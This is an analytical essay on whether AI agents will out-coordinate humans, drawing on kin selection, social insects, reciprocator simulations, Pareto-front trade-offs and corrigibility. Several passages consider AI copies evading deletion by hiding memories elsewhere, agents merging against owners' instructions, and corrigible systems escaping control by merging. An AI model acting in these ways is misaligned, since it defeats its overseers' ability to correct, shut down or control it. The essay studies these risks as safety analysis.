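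Suppose ten AI agents share a pool of money. Any agent can spend $1 to add $3 to the pool, which the ten then divide equally. If all of them contribute, each receives $3 and ends up $2 better off. If one stops contributing, the pool falls to $27, so the free rider gains $2.70 and the others gain $1.70 each. A developer who makes more copies of whichever agent earned most will copy the free rider. After enough rounds, no agent contributes and none earns anything.

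Dai replied that the argument was about cooperation with some mechanism for making it mutual, not one-sided generosity. A merger is one such mechanism, because it leaves no separate party to cheat. People have mechanisms of this kind too. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which limited the number of licences in the 1970s and divided the water into numbered spots. The fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day so that everybody had a turn at the best ones, and they policed the system themselves.

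The reply answers the simplest version of the objection, because a free rider can't benefit from a pool that only contributors can draw from. But the mechanism that excludes free riders has to come from somewhere, and selection among individuals may not produce it.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection can favour helping others even if they never return the favour. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, pointed out that a gene spreads if it adds enough copies of itself to the next generation, whichever animals carry those copies. Relatives often carry the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives may be helping itself. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, write the rule as

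rB − C > 0

where C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the recipient gains and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a common ancestor.

For full siblings, r is one half. If a bird gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more, rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so the gene for helping spreads. If the sister raises only 1.5 more, rB is 0.75 and the gene dies out. For clones, r is 1, so the gene spreads in both cases. Among clones, selection favours any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses.

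Biologists still dispute how general the rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) concludes that there is a family of such rules, suited to different ways one individual's behaviour can affect another's success. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) reports that the simple version always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in a population of robots, even though the robots violated several of its usual assumptions.

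### What evolution builds when conflict is low

A few times in the history of life, individuals that used to reproduce separately have joined into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Cells became animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with a queen and workers that rarely or never breed. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions. According to West and colleagues, such a transition requires that members be unable to reproduce outside the group and that there be almost no conflict within it. Many cooperative species do not meet both conditions.

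| Group | Members can reproduce only as part of the group | Almost no conflict within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular slime moulds, whose cells live apart until food runs out | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes |
| Cells in an animal's body | Yes | Yes |

Evolution has therefore produced groups that coordinate far more tightly than any human society, though on a narrower range of tasks. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing debate over whether human society might one day become such a group, with people in the position of cells or ants.

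Whether a group can make the transition depends largely on how it forms. An animal's body grows from a single cell, so its cells start out as clones. According to West and colleagues, many species form bodies by gathering separate cells together, and none of these has made the transition. Insect families show a similar pattern: *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with only one male in her life. A worker in such a colony is, on average, as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own offspring, so selection favours raising siblings as soon as she can do it slightly more efficiently than raising her own young.

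Some colonies later lost this close relatedness and now rely on policing. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, used an estimate that a honeybee queen mates with about eight males. The average relatedness between her daughters is then about 0.31. If she had mated once, it would be 0.75, which is above one half because a male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes on all of it. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.16 on average to other workers' sons. Each worker therefore gains if other workers' eggs fail. Honeybee workers eat those eggs, and they don't have to care about the good of the colony to do so.

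Biologists disagree about how much such policing contributed to the transitions. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes Jacobus Boomsma's view that it contributed little, because lifelong pairing had already aligned the interests of everyone in the colony. Bourke accepts that policing contributed little in bodies, whose cells begin as clones, but disagrees about insects. Even in a family with one father, a worker who replaces the queen gains her own offspring, while her sisters have to raise nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Bourke thinks colonies grew larger as they got such conflicts under control, and that their size then made it harder for any one worker to take over.

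The disagreement resembles the one between Dai and Hanson about whether differences in values cause most coordination costs. The biological evidence supports Dai to the extent that the closest cooperation arose among individuals whose interests already matched. The great success of social insects also gives some support to Dai's premise about competition. But their cooperation usually stops at the edge of the colony, and ants of the same species from neighbouring nests often fight to the death.

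### Selecting whole teams

The free-rider problem changes if selection acts on teams. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that altruism could spread among small tribes, because tribes with more altruists would grow faster. Hamilton objected that the altruists' share would still fall within every tribe until none were left. Altruism could last only if the tribes re-sorted themselves from time to time, so that altruists were again concentrated in some of them.

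A developer can copy whole teams of agents, which evolution can't easily do. In the shared pool example, a team of ten contributors gains $20 in total, while a team with one free rider gains $18. Copying the highest-earning agents spreads the free riders, as before. If the developer instead compares whole teams and copies the best one with every member intact, this removes the free riders, even though the agents and payments are the same.

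Several writers expect competition to favour minds that coordinate well. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy run by emulations, software copies of particular human brains, in which employers usually copy whole teams together. Most of these workers exist only for a short task. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that selection among copied emulations would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extends the argument to AI programs and compares the resulting groups to social insects and multicellular bodies. In both versions of the argument, such groups could override human values, but they might also help to solve global coordination problems.

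Exact copies don't necessarily cooperate. Many single-celled organisms reproduce by dividing, so their populations may be largely clones, yet Hamilton noted that they seem to compete about as hard as other species. One of his explanations was that a new selfish mutation isn't shared with any other cell. The mutant's relatedness to the others is zero at the changed gene, so the mutation spreads at first, even if it later harms the mutant's descendants. Clones also become less related as mutations build up. Hamilton calculated that their relatedness takes tens of thousands of generations to fall to that of siblings, which is more than a year for a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. Cells in a small body have much less time to diverge, but in larger bodies some do, which can lead to cancer.

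AI developers could control this kind of drift better than bodies do, because they can compare each copy of a model with the original and replace any that has changed. But many useful AI agents will learn on the job, and their copies will diverge within days. If one temporary copy learns to avoid deletion by hiding its memories on another computer, and nobody notices, it will outlast the copies that accept deletion, as a cancer cell outlives its neighbours. Such a change is most likely to spread where copies can reproduce without approval from a person or another program.

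Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour will spread over many generations, so it doesn't imply that a newly copied AI will care about the other copies. Natural selection gave worker bees their behaviour over millions of years, while an AI model's treatment of its copies comes from its training. The models in Long and Teplica's experiment had no consistent policy towards their copies. Selection among teams could produce one, but only over many rounds or if a developer rewarded it directly.

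### An agent that looks for its own kind

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule can come from sources other than family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise one another by some sign, such as a green beard, and help only those who have it. The weakness is that a cheat might grow the beard without helping.

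In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues designed an agent that uses behaviour as the sign. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

U = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player follows the same rule)

The sum runs over all the other players. The agent starts out 50% confident that any stranger follows its rule, and revises that figure after every action it sees. Suppose it can pay 1 to give another player 3. At 50% confidence, giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it gives. If the other player keeps refusing to help in return, the agent's confidence falls, and below one third it stops giving. The agent also takes into account what the other player believed at the time, so it doesn't lose confidence in a fellow reciprocator for refusing to help someone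 who seemed selfish.

Most simulations of this kind repeat one game with fixed payoffs, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues generated a new game for every interaction, varying the number of players and options and the costs and benefits. Their population of ten mixed reciprocators with selfish players, who care only about their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff equally. Players were more likely to imitate those with higher scores, so successful types became more common. Selfish players did best when each pair met only once or twice, but reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times.

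They could also succeed when no pair met twice, as long as enough interactions were public. But this depended on everybody seeing the same thing. If players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions they watched, the selfish type won.

The agent then played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and an extortion strategy designed to get more than its partner. Reciprocators became the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were mistakes, while the reciprocators coped with two to three times that rate. The reciprocators failed mainly when games were very short, errors were frequent or cooperation produced little gain.

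These results support Dai's reply to the free-rider objection, because cooperators that were better at reading their partners won in conditions where simpler cooperators lost to defectors. But the simulations made the agent's task easier by including every type of player it would meet in its initial list of possibilities. None of its rivals cooperated for many rounds in order to cheat when the stakes were highest, as a capable AI might well do. The researchers argue that nobody can fake the agent's behaviour without adopting it, which is reassuring over a long series of similar deals but not before a single enormous one.

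The agent is also what they call a parochial cooperator, meaning that it gives no weight to the welfare of players it believes follow a different rule. If AI systems came to cooperate in this way, they might give no weight to the welfare of people.

### Who does the selecting

Partnerships between species are a closer parallel to AI than bees are, because developers and customers choose which AI systems to copy, while nobody chooses which bees will breed. Legumes supply more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid get rid of bacteria that fail to glow. West and colleagues explain that sanctions like these can keep the bacteria cooperative even when they are unrelated to one another. This favours bacteria that serve the host, and companies can likewise be expected to pay for AI systems that serve the company.

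Good coordination inside a company clearly gives it a competitive advantage. Dai expects a firm whose workers are all AI systems aligned with the chief executive to outgrow today's companies, because it would avoid most of their internal coordination costs. It could also take over its suppliers and remove some of the waste that comes from separate companies each adding a profit margin.

Suppose one monopoly makes engines for $20 each and another puts them into boats at no further cost. Nobody will buy a boat at $100, and each dollar off that price adds one buyer. If the two firms set their prices separately, the engine sells for $60 and the boat for $80. They sell 20 boats and make a combined profit of $1,200. A single firm would charge $60 per boat, sell 40 and make $1,600, so customers and owners would both gain. Dai suggests that some countries might go further and put all their productive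 resources under one AI, and that they would then outcompete countries that refused.

None of this requires AI systems with different owners to coordinate, and their incentives to do so are much weaker. In a hypothetical market for negotiating agents, each successful deal creates a gain of 10. A tough agent insists on 8, and an easy-going one accepts whatever it can get. Two easy-going agents take 5 each, a tough agent takes 8 from an easy-going one, and two tough agents get nothing. While most agents are easy-going, buyers do better with a tough one. The two types earn the same once 60% of agents are tough. At that point, more than a third of negotiations fail and the average agent earns 3.2, compared with 5 if every agent were easy-going.

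An agent that insists on an equal split would solve this if most others did the same, because a tough agent would then get nothing. But the first such agent would earn only 2 on average, so buyers would have no reason to choose it. Agents that could recognise one another, as Kleiman-Weiner's reciprocators do, might have a better chance. Competition can therefore favour a design that makes the whole market coordinate worse, even when every buyer chooses sensibly.

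Owners may also forbid some kinds of coordination. If the agents of two rival shops agree to raise prices, both owners profit at their customers' expense, and in most countries the owners could face prosecution. A company may well bar its agents from talking to a competitor's agents at all. Merging the two companies' agents is even less attractive to most owners, because the merged agent would pursue a compromise between the companies' aims and neither company could be sure of controlling it.

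A group, an AI system and the system's owner can therefore benefit from different things. A free rider benefits itself but harms its team. A temporary copy that accepts deletion may serve its team and its owner, but not itself if it has any wish to continue. Two agents that merged against their owners' instructions might advance their own aims very well, but their developers would presumably try to prevent anyone from building such agents again. As long as owners decide what to copy, both deliberate engineering and market selection favour coordination only when it benefits the owner.

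Competition between owners could still push them towards arrangements that few of them want. Assadi compares this with the spread of farming. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Almost everyone ended up farming, although nobody had chosen this for humanity. If companies that let their agents make binding deals with outsiders grew faster than cautious ones, the cautious ones might have to do the same or go out of business.

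Assadi names three things that could stop this competitive pressure: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or defences good enough for a country to ignore its rivals. Companies have weaker versions of these protections, such as regulation that also binds their competitors. Without them, an owner's reluctance would slow the spread of AI systems that coordinate across companies but might not prevent it.

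## Would trade-offs keep artificial minds near human norms?

Competition might reward coordination and still favor all-round designs that coordinate no better than people, if coordinating well conflicts with some other quality that owners or markets want. Similarly, great sprinters rarely win marathons, because the muscles that suit one race are a burden in the other. Dai's last premise is that no such conflict will cancel the advantage of coordinating well.

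### How trade-offs limit living things

In 2012 Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues proposed a mathematical theory of such conflicts in biology. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) explains the theory and works out what happens when its assumptions fail. The theory treats an animal as a list of measurements, such as the length and depth of its beak, so that every possible animal is a point in a space. Each task has a performance function that scores every point, and the highest-scoring point is the task's archetype. An animal's fitness rises with each of its scores, but habitats differ in how much each score counts.

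Selection should remove a design if another one is better at every task. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, where no design can be improved at one task without getting worse at another. The front has a simple shape if each task has a single best design (its archetype), performance falls with distance from the archetype, and distance is measured the same way for every task.

*ParTIpy* (2026), which describes software for applying the theory, gives the example of Darwin's finches, whose beaks can't be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking up insects. Suppose the ideal beak is 10 mm long and 14 mm deep for seeds, and 20 mm long and 6 mm deep for insects. A beak 19 mm long and 15 mm deep is about 9 mm away from both ideals. A beak 15 mm long and 10 mm deep, halfway between them, is 6.4 mm away from each, so it is better at both jobs. The same reasoning rules out every beak that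 isn't on the straight line between the two ideals, or archetypes.

With three tasks the front is a triangle, and with four it is a pyramid with four corners. Every design on the front is a weighted average of the archetypes. For three tasks,

v = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₃

where v is the design, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the archetypes, and the weights θ are never negative and add up to 1. Specialists are near the corners and generalists are in the middle. Sheftel and colleagues proved that the edges curve if the tasks measure distance differently. The curves are usually mild, but if performance depends far more on some traits than on others, the triangle can break into separate pieces.

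In *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015) tested the theory on the body mass and longest recorded lifespan of 2,105 species of birds and mammals. On a logarithmic scale, the species roughly fill a triangle, with whales near one corner (about 30 tonnes and 80 years), shrews near another (4.5 grams and about three years) and bats near the third (about 8 grams and 29 years). No species in the data is both very heavy and short-lived. Shuffled versions of the data rarely fitted a triangle as well as the real data did (p = 0.005).

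The species near each corner suggest what the three tasks are. Shrews and mice have large, frequent litters, which makes sense if predators are likely to kill them soon. Whales and elephants have few predators and put their effort into one offspring at a time. Bats weigh little more than shrews but can live nine times as long, probably because flying keeps them away from predators. The naked mole rat, which lives underground, is near the same corner as bats.

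Critics doubt that such triangles are evidence of trade-offs. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang (2021) simulated traits that changed at random, without natural selection, along the branches of a family tree. The standard test still detected a significant front in 75 of 100 simulated data sets. Closely related species inherit similar traits, which can produce clusters that look like corners. When Sun and Zhang made all the species equally related, the false results disappeared.

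Alon's group replied with a stricter test in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021). They swapped traits only between the closest relatives, which keeps most of the effect of shared ancestry. The mass and longevity triangle still fitted the real data better than the swapped data, though less decisively than before (p = 0.024). Another team's test had found no significant triangle, but Adler and colleagues say that test produced impossible values and triangles 13 times too large on average.

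Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from ammonites, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells. Adler and colleagues report that only five genera (groups of closely related species) survived one mass extinction and only two survived another. Both times, the survivors' descendants refilled the same triangle of shell shapes. Inherited resemblance doesn't easily explain why the descendants of so few survivors would refill it twice.

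If the theory applies to minds, engineers could search more widely than evolution did and still find that all the successful designs were compromises between a few archetypes. But the archetypes depend on the materials. A steel beak could be much thinner than a finch's and still crack seeds, so the whole line of compromises would move. The theory also assumes that species have already evolved to the best compromise for their surroundings. If people haven't reached it for coordination with strangers, which mattered much less when they lived in small bands, engineers might improve on them without making anything else worse.

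### A trade-off can fix shares without fixing levels

Suppose that a developer has a budget B, which could be computing power or training time, and spends a share s of it on coordination and the rest on solo skill, meaning how well the AI works alone. The design's competitive success is

[B(1 − s)]^0.8 × [Bs]^0.2

so solo skill matters more, but a design with no coordination at all fails. The two exponents add up to 1, which means that B can be moved outside the brackets, and the expression becomes B × (1 − s)^0.8 × s^0.2. The best share therefore doesn't depend on the budget. It is the one at which moving a little money either way brings no gain, so that 0.8/(1 − s) = 0.2/s, which gives s = 0.2.

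| Budget | Share spent on coordination | Coordination | Solo skill | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 | 45.0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 60.6 |

Suppose people are the best design for a budget of 10, with a coordination level of 2. With a budget of 100, the best design still spends a fifth on coordination, which gives it a coordination level of 20. A rival that kept coordination at the human level and spent the rest on solo skill would be about a quarter less successful. Every unit spent on coordination is a unit not spent on solo skill, but that trade-off doesn't keep coordination near the human level.

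Better materials have a similar effect. If engineers found a method that produced ten times as much coordination per unit of budget, the best share would still be 20%, and a budget of 10 would produce a coordination level of 20. Changes in what competition rewards could raise or lower the level. If the exponent on coordination fell from 0.2 to 0.02 as the budget rose from 10 to 100, the best share would fall to 2% and the level would stay at 2.

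Coordination could also stay near the human level if more of it brought no benefit. Suppose this is true above level 2. The best design then puts 2 units of its resources into coordination, however many it has, and the rest into solo skill. This may be roughly true of an AI that mostly deals with people. An AI that arranges appointments with plumbers gains little from being able to exchange proofs about its source code, because plumbers can't read them. The limit would matter less as more of its partners became AI systems.

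### Why haven't people already evolved to coordinate better?

A similar question arises when people try to improve the human body with medicine. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest asking why, if a proposed improvement would be so beneficial, we have not already evolved to have it. Unless there is a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. One can ask Dai the same question about coordination. If minds could coordinate much better than people do, and this would help them compete, why didn't natural selection make people better at it?

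Bostrom and colleagues give three kinds of good answer. One is that the trade-offs have changed since the trait evolved. Our ancestors needed to notice predators while they worked, but an office worker would do better with less awareness of their surroundings and more concentration. A brain that used more energy could be a disadvantage when food was scarce but an advantage now. Much of this applies to AI, since data centres don't depend on food and an AI negotiator may deal with thousands of strangers a day.

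Another answer is that evolution couldn't produce the trait, even if it would have been useful. For example, no animal could grow a silicon chip. Evolution also gets stuck when the small steps toward a better design make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which people might be better off without. A smaller appendix seems more likely to become infected, so gradual shrinking would kill people before the organ disappeared. Evolution can also be slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, which is about 230,000 years for humans.

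Peacocks' tails resemble a failure of coordination. Peahens prefer males with large tails, so a male with a small tail leaves few offspring, and a peahen who chose him would have unattractive sons. The species would probably be better off if every male grew a smaller tail, but no bird can make that change alone. Engineers who design a whole population of AI agents at once don't have this problem, although rival companies might.

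The third answer is that evolution's standards differ from ours. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could easily have made us more compassionate, and probably didn't because more compassion wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce. More compassionate people might have spared enemies who later attacked them, or failed to make credible threats. Society might still be better off if people took the drug. Similarly, the owners of AI systems may want agents that never seek advantages for themselves, even if such agents would do badly without an owner.

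The challenge supports Dai most clearly on copying and merging, where the obstacles were biological. It is harder to answer for honesty. Bostrom and colleagues warn that showing evolution couldn't have used one particular method isn't enough, because it might have produced the same effect another way. Evolution couldn't give people readable source code, but it could have given them faces that always revealed their intentions. Blushing is a small step in that direction, but many people can still lie convincingly, probably because someone who can't hide anything is easy to exploit. AI systems that can't hide anything might be easy to exploit too.

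### Are brains already close to the limit?

If the human brain were close to the best mind that physics allows, no ability could improve much. Cannell is the best-known defender of a view like this. Yudkowsky had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. In a follow-up essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell replied that the comparison was misleading because it measured the brain against machines that nobody knows how to make practical.

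Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second at its synapses (the connections between neurons) on about 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules each. A brain a million times as efficient would use only 10^−19 joules per operation. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at body temperature is lower, about 3 × 10^−21 joules, but reliable computing takes considerably more than the minimum, and a synaptic operation is more complicated than switching one bit. Cannell concludes that no ordinary computer could be a million times as efficient as the brain. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might achieve this in theory, but Cannell expects them to be larger, more fragile or limited in other ways.

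Cannell claims that the brain is close to a practical Pareto front, where improving energy use would mean giving up something else, such as size or reliability. Cannell was mainly arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites itself and becomes vastly more capable within days, and has never argued that AI can't surpass people. In the first essay, Cannell expects AI systems in data centres to take over most of the better-paid intellectual jobs.

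Nobody can yet check how close the brain is to this Pareto front, because that requires a list of the brain's tasks. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* (2022) applies Alon's theory to nerve cells, weighing what they do against the energy they use. It notes that researchers still don't fully understand what most neurons and circuits do.

Critics in the comments on Cannell's first essay mostly objected that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. One wrote that a superintelligent AI could build a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled a comparison with flight, in which birds may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is much faster and can carry hundreds of people. An inefficient machine can beat a small, efficient animal if somebody can afford to run it. The same critic said Cannell had accepted that energy would not tightly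 constrain early human-level AI.

The critics are right about this. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains. Even if its chips were a thousand times less efficient than neurons, it could do the work of 5,000 brains. In the budget example, Cannell's argument implies a limit on how much ability each unit of budget provides, but not on the size of the budget. A larger budget also produces more ability when it goes into one mind than when it is split among several. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain have adapted to each other.

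Even a perfectly efficient brain could be bad at coordination, because energy per operation doesn't affect whether a partner can see its plans or trust its promises. Cannell also argues from software that evolution repeatedly found the same learning methods, so a far better one is unlikely to exist. But an AI that learns much as a person does could still coordinate better if it could copy itself or show others how it will decide.

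### Trade-offs that come with coordination

The more relevant conflicts are between coordination itself and other things that a design needs.

Openness makes it easier to reach agreements, but it also makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose an AI shows its code to a potential partner. If the partner is honest, the AI gains 10 from the deal. If the partner is dishonest, it uses the code to find a weakness, and the AI loses 40. Openness then benefits the AI on average only if more than 80% of partners are honest. Below that, a secretive design is better for the AI, even if everyone would gain if all agents were open.

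People deal with this problem by trusting some partners more than others. Diamond dealers in New York have traditionally agreed large sales with a handshake, in a close community where a cheat would soon have no one to trade with. AI systems could do the same, and they might also be able to reveal less about themselves. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI might use one to prove that it will pay on delivery while hiding the highest price it would pay. Large neural networks are still too hard to interpret for this, but a wider search might find minds that are easy enough to interpret.

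Copies of one AI usually understand each other well, but a trick that fools one copy is likely to fool them all. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on any given model. The chance that it works on all ten agents in a team is 1% if they are copies of one model, but one in 10^20 if they are ten models with unrelated weaknesses. Real models from different companies fall somewhere in between, since they often make the same mistakes. An owner who worries about all the agents failing together may prefer a varied team, even if its members understand each other less well.

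Standardising only what the agents need to share can reduce this conflict. Web browsers from rival companies run different code but display the same pages because they follow the same published rules. Agents could likewise share rules for making offers and checking promises but differ in every other way. A loose group is less efficient than one large mind but easier to improve. *AGIs as collectives* points out that a group can redesign its own rules for working together, while the parts of a single mind fit together too rigidly for that.

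Faster thinking makes it harder to coordinate over long distances, because no design can send messages faster than light. Light in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, and a reply takes as long to come back. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would experience that round trip as a delay of more than three minutes. It could wait, which wastes its speed, or act before it hears from its partners. Cannell mentions the same problem inside computers, where delays become more of an obstacle as circuits get larger.

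If every agent in a group talks to every other, the number of channels grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so ten agents need 45 channels and a thousand need 499,500. Groups can reduce this number by working through managers, as companies do, but then information passes through more agents and some of it gets lost. AI systems can't avoid this trade-off entirely, though each message takes them less time and effort than it takes people. The trade-off limits how well minds can coordinate, but the limit is probably far above what human organisations achieve.

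### Human correction against merging

Better hardware can't resolve a conflict that Dai identified between keeping AI systems under human control and letting them merge. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut down or modify them and any successors they create. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that isn't corrigible in the same way.

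Suppose people can shut down one AI system but not another, and the two AIs consider building a shared successor. No successor would satisfy both. If people can shut it down, the second AI will probably refuse, because the first AI's owner would control everything the second cares about. If nobody can shut it down, the first AI will have escaped its owner's control by merging, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do.

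Two AI systems that are corrigible to different owners have a milder version of the problem. If they merged and gave each owner an off switch, either owner could destroy what the other had put in. If the switch worked only when both owners agreed, either could keep a dangerous system running. Companies settle similar questions in joint ventures with boards, voting rules and contracts. Two owners could probably do the same, but they would rely on human negotiation and courts, and the merger would be about as hard as one between companies.

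If an owner can change an AI's instructions at any time, the AI's promise is no more reliable than the owner's. A seller's agent might prove that its current program will deliver the goods, but that doesn't assure the buyer if the owner can replace the program before delivery. The buyer would still have to rely on the owner's reputation or a legal contract. The AI would save time on bargaining, but its ability to enforce agreements would stay close to the human level. An owner could get better deals by giving up the power to change some of the AI's instructions until each deal was complete.

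The conflict between human control of AI systems and their ability to coordinate could plausibly keep coordination near human norms, but only as long as people insist on control, and competition between owners could weaken that insistence. Dai mentioned the conflict as a problem for safety, because an approach to safety that aims to keep AI competitive would also have to preserve its ability to coordinate. Laws requiring every developer to keep its systems correctable would remove the advantage of giving up control, if governments could enforce them.

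### Does a wider search remove trade-offs?

The theory of Pareto fronts partly supports Dai's view that a cancelling trade-off becomes less likely as designers explore more minds. Adding designs to a search can't make the front worse, because the old designs are still available. If engineers find a mind that is better at everything, they no longer have to accept the old compromise.

But the winner can still get worse at coordination as the search widens. Suppose the best design so far has a coordination level of 2 and a solo skill of 8, for a success score of 6.1 by the formula above. A wider search finds a design with a coordination level of 1 and a solo skill of 40, which wins with a score of 19.1. A still wider search might find one with the same solo skill and a coordination level of 20, which would score 34.8. Dai's claim is about where such a search eventually leads, and the winners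 along the way may coordinate worse than people do.

Coordination among AI systems is also a young branch of engineering. Cannell observes that designs in a new field start far from the best possible trade-offs, so engineers can improve one quality without sacrificing much of another, and that these easy gains run out as the field matures. Experiments with teams of AI agents fit the early stage, since adding a few rules or a designated leader often produced large gains. These gains don't show how much more coordination can improve before other qualities get worse.

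Dai asked for a specific reason to expect a trade-off, and there is one for openness and one for human correction. Dai's argument about wider search applies to openness, because better methods of proof may make openness safer. The argument doesn't apply to correction, because no AI can give its partners a promise that nobody can change while leaving its owner free to change it.
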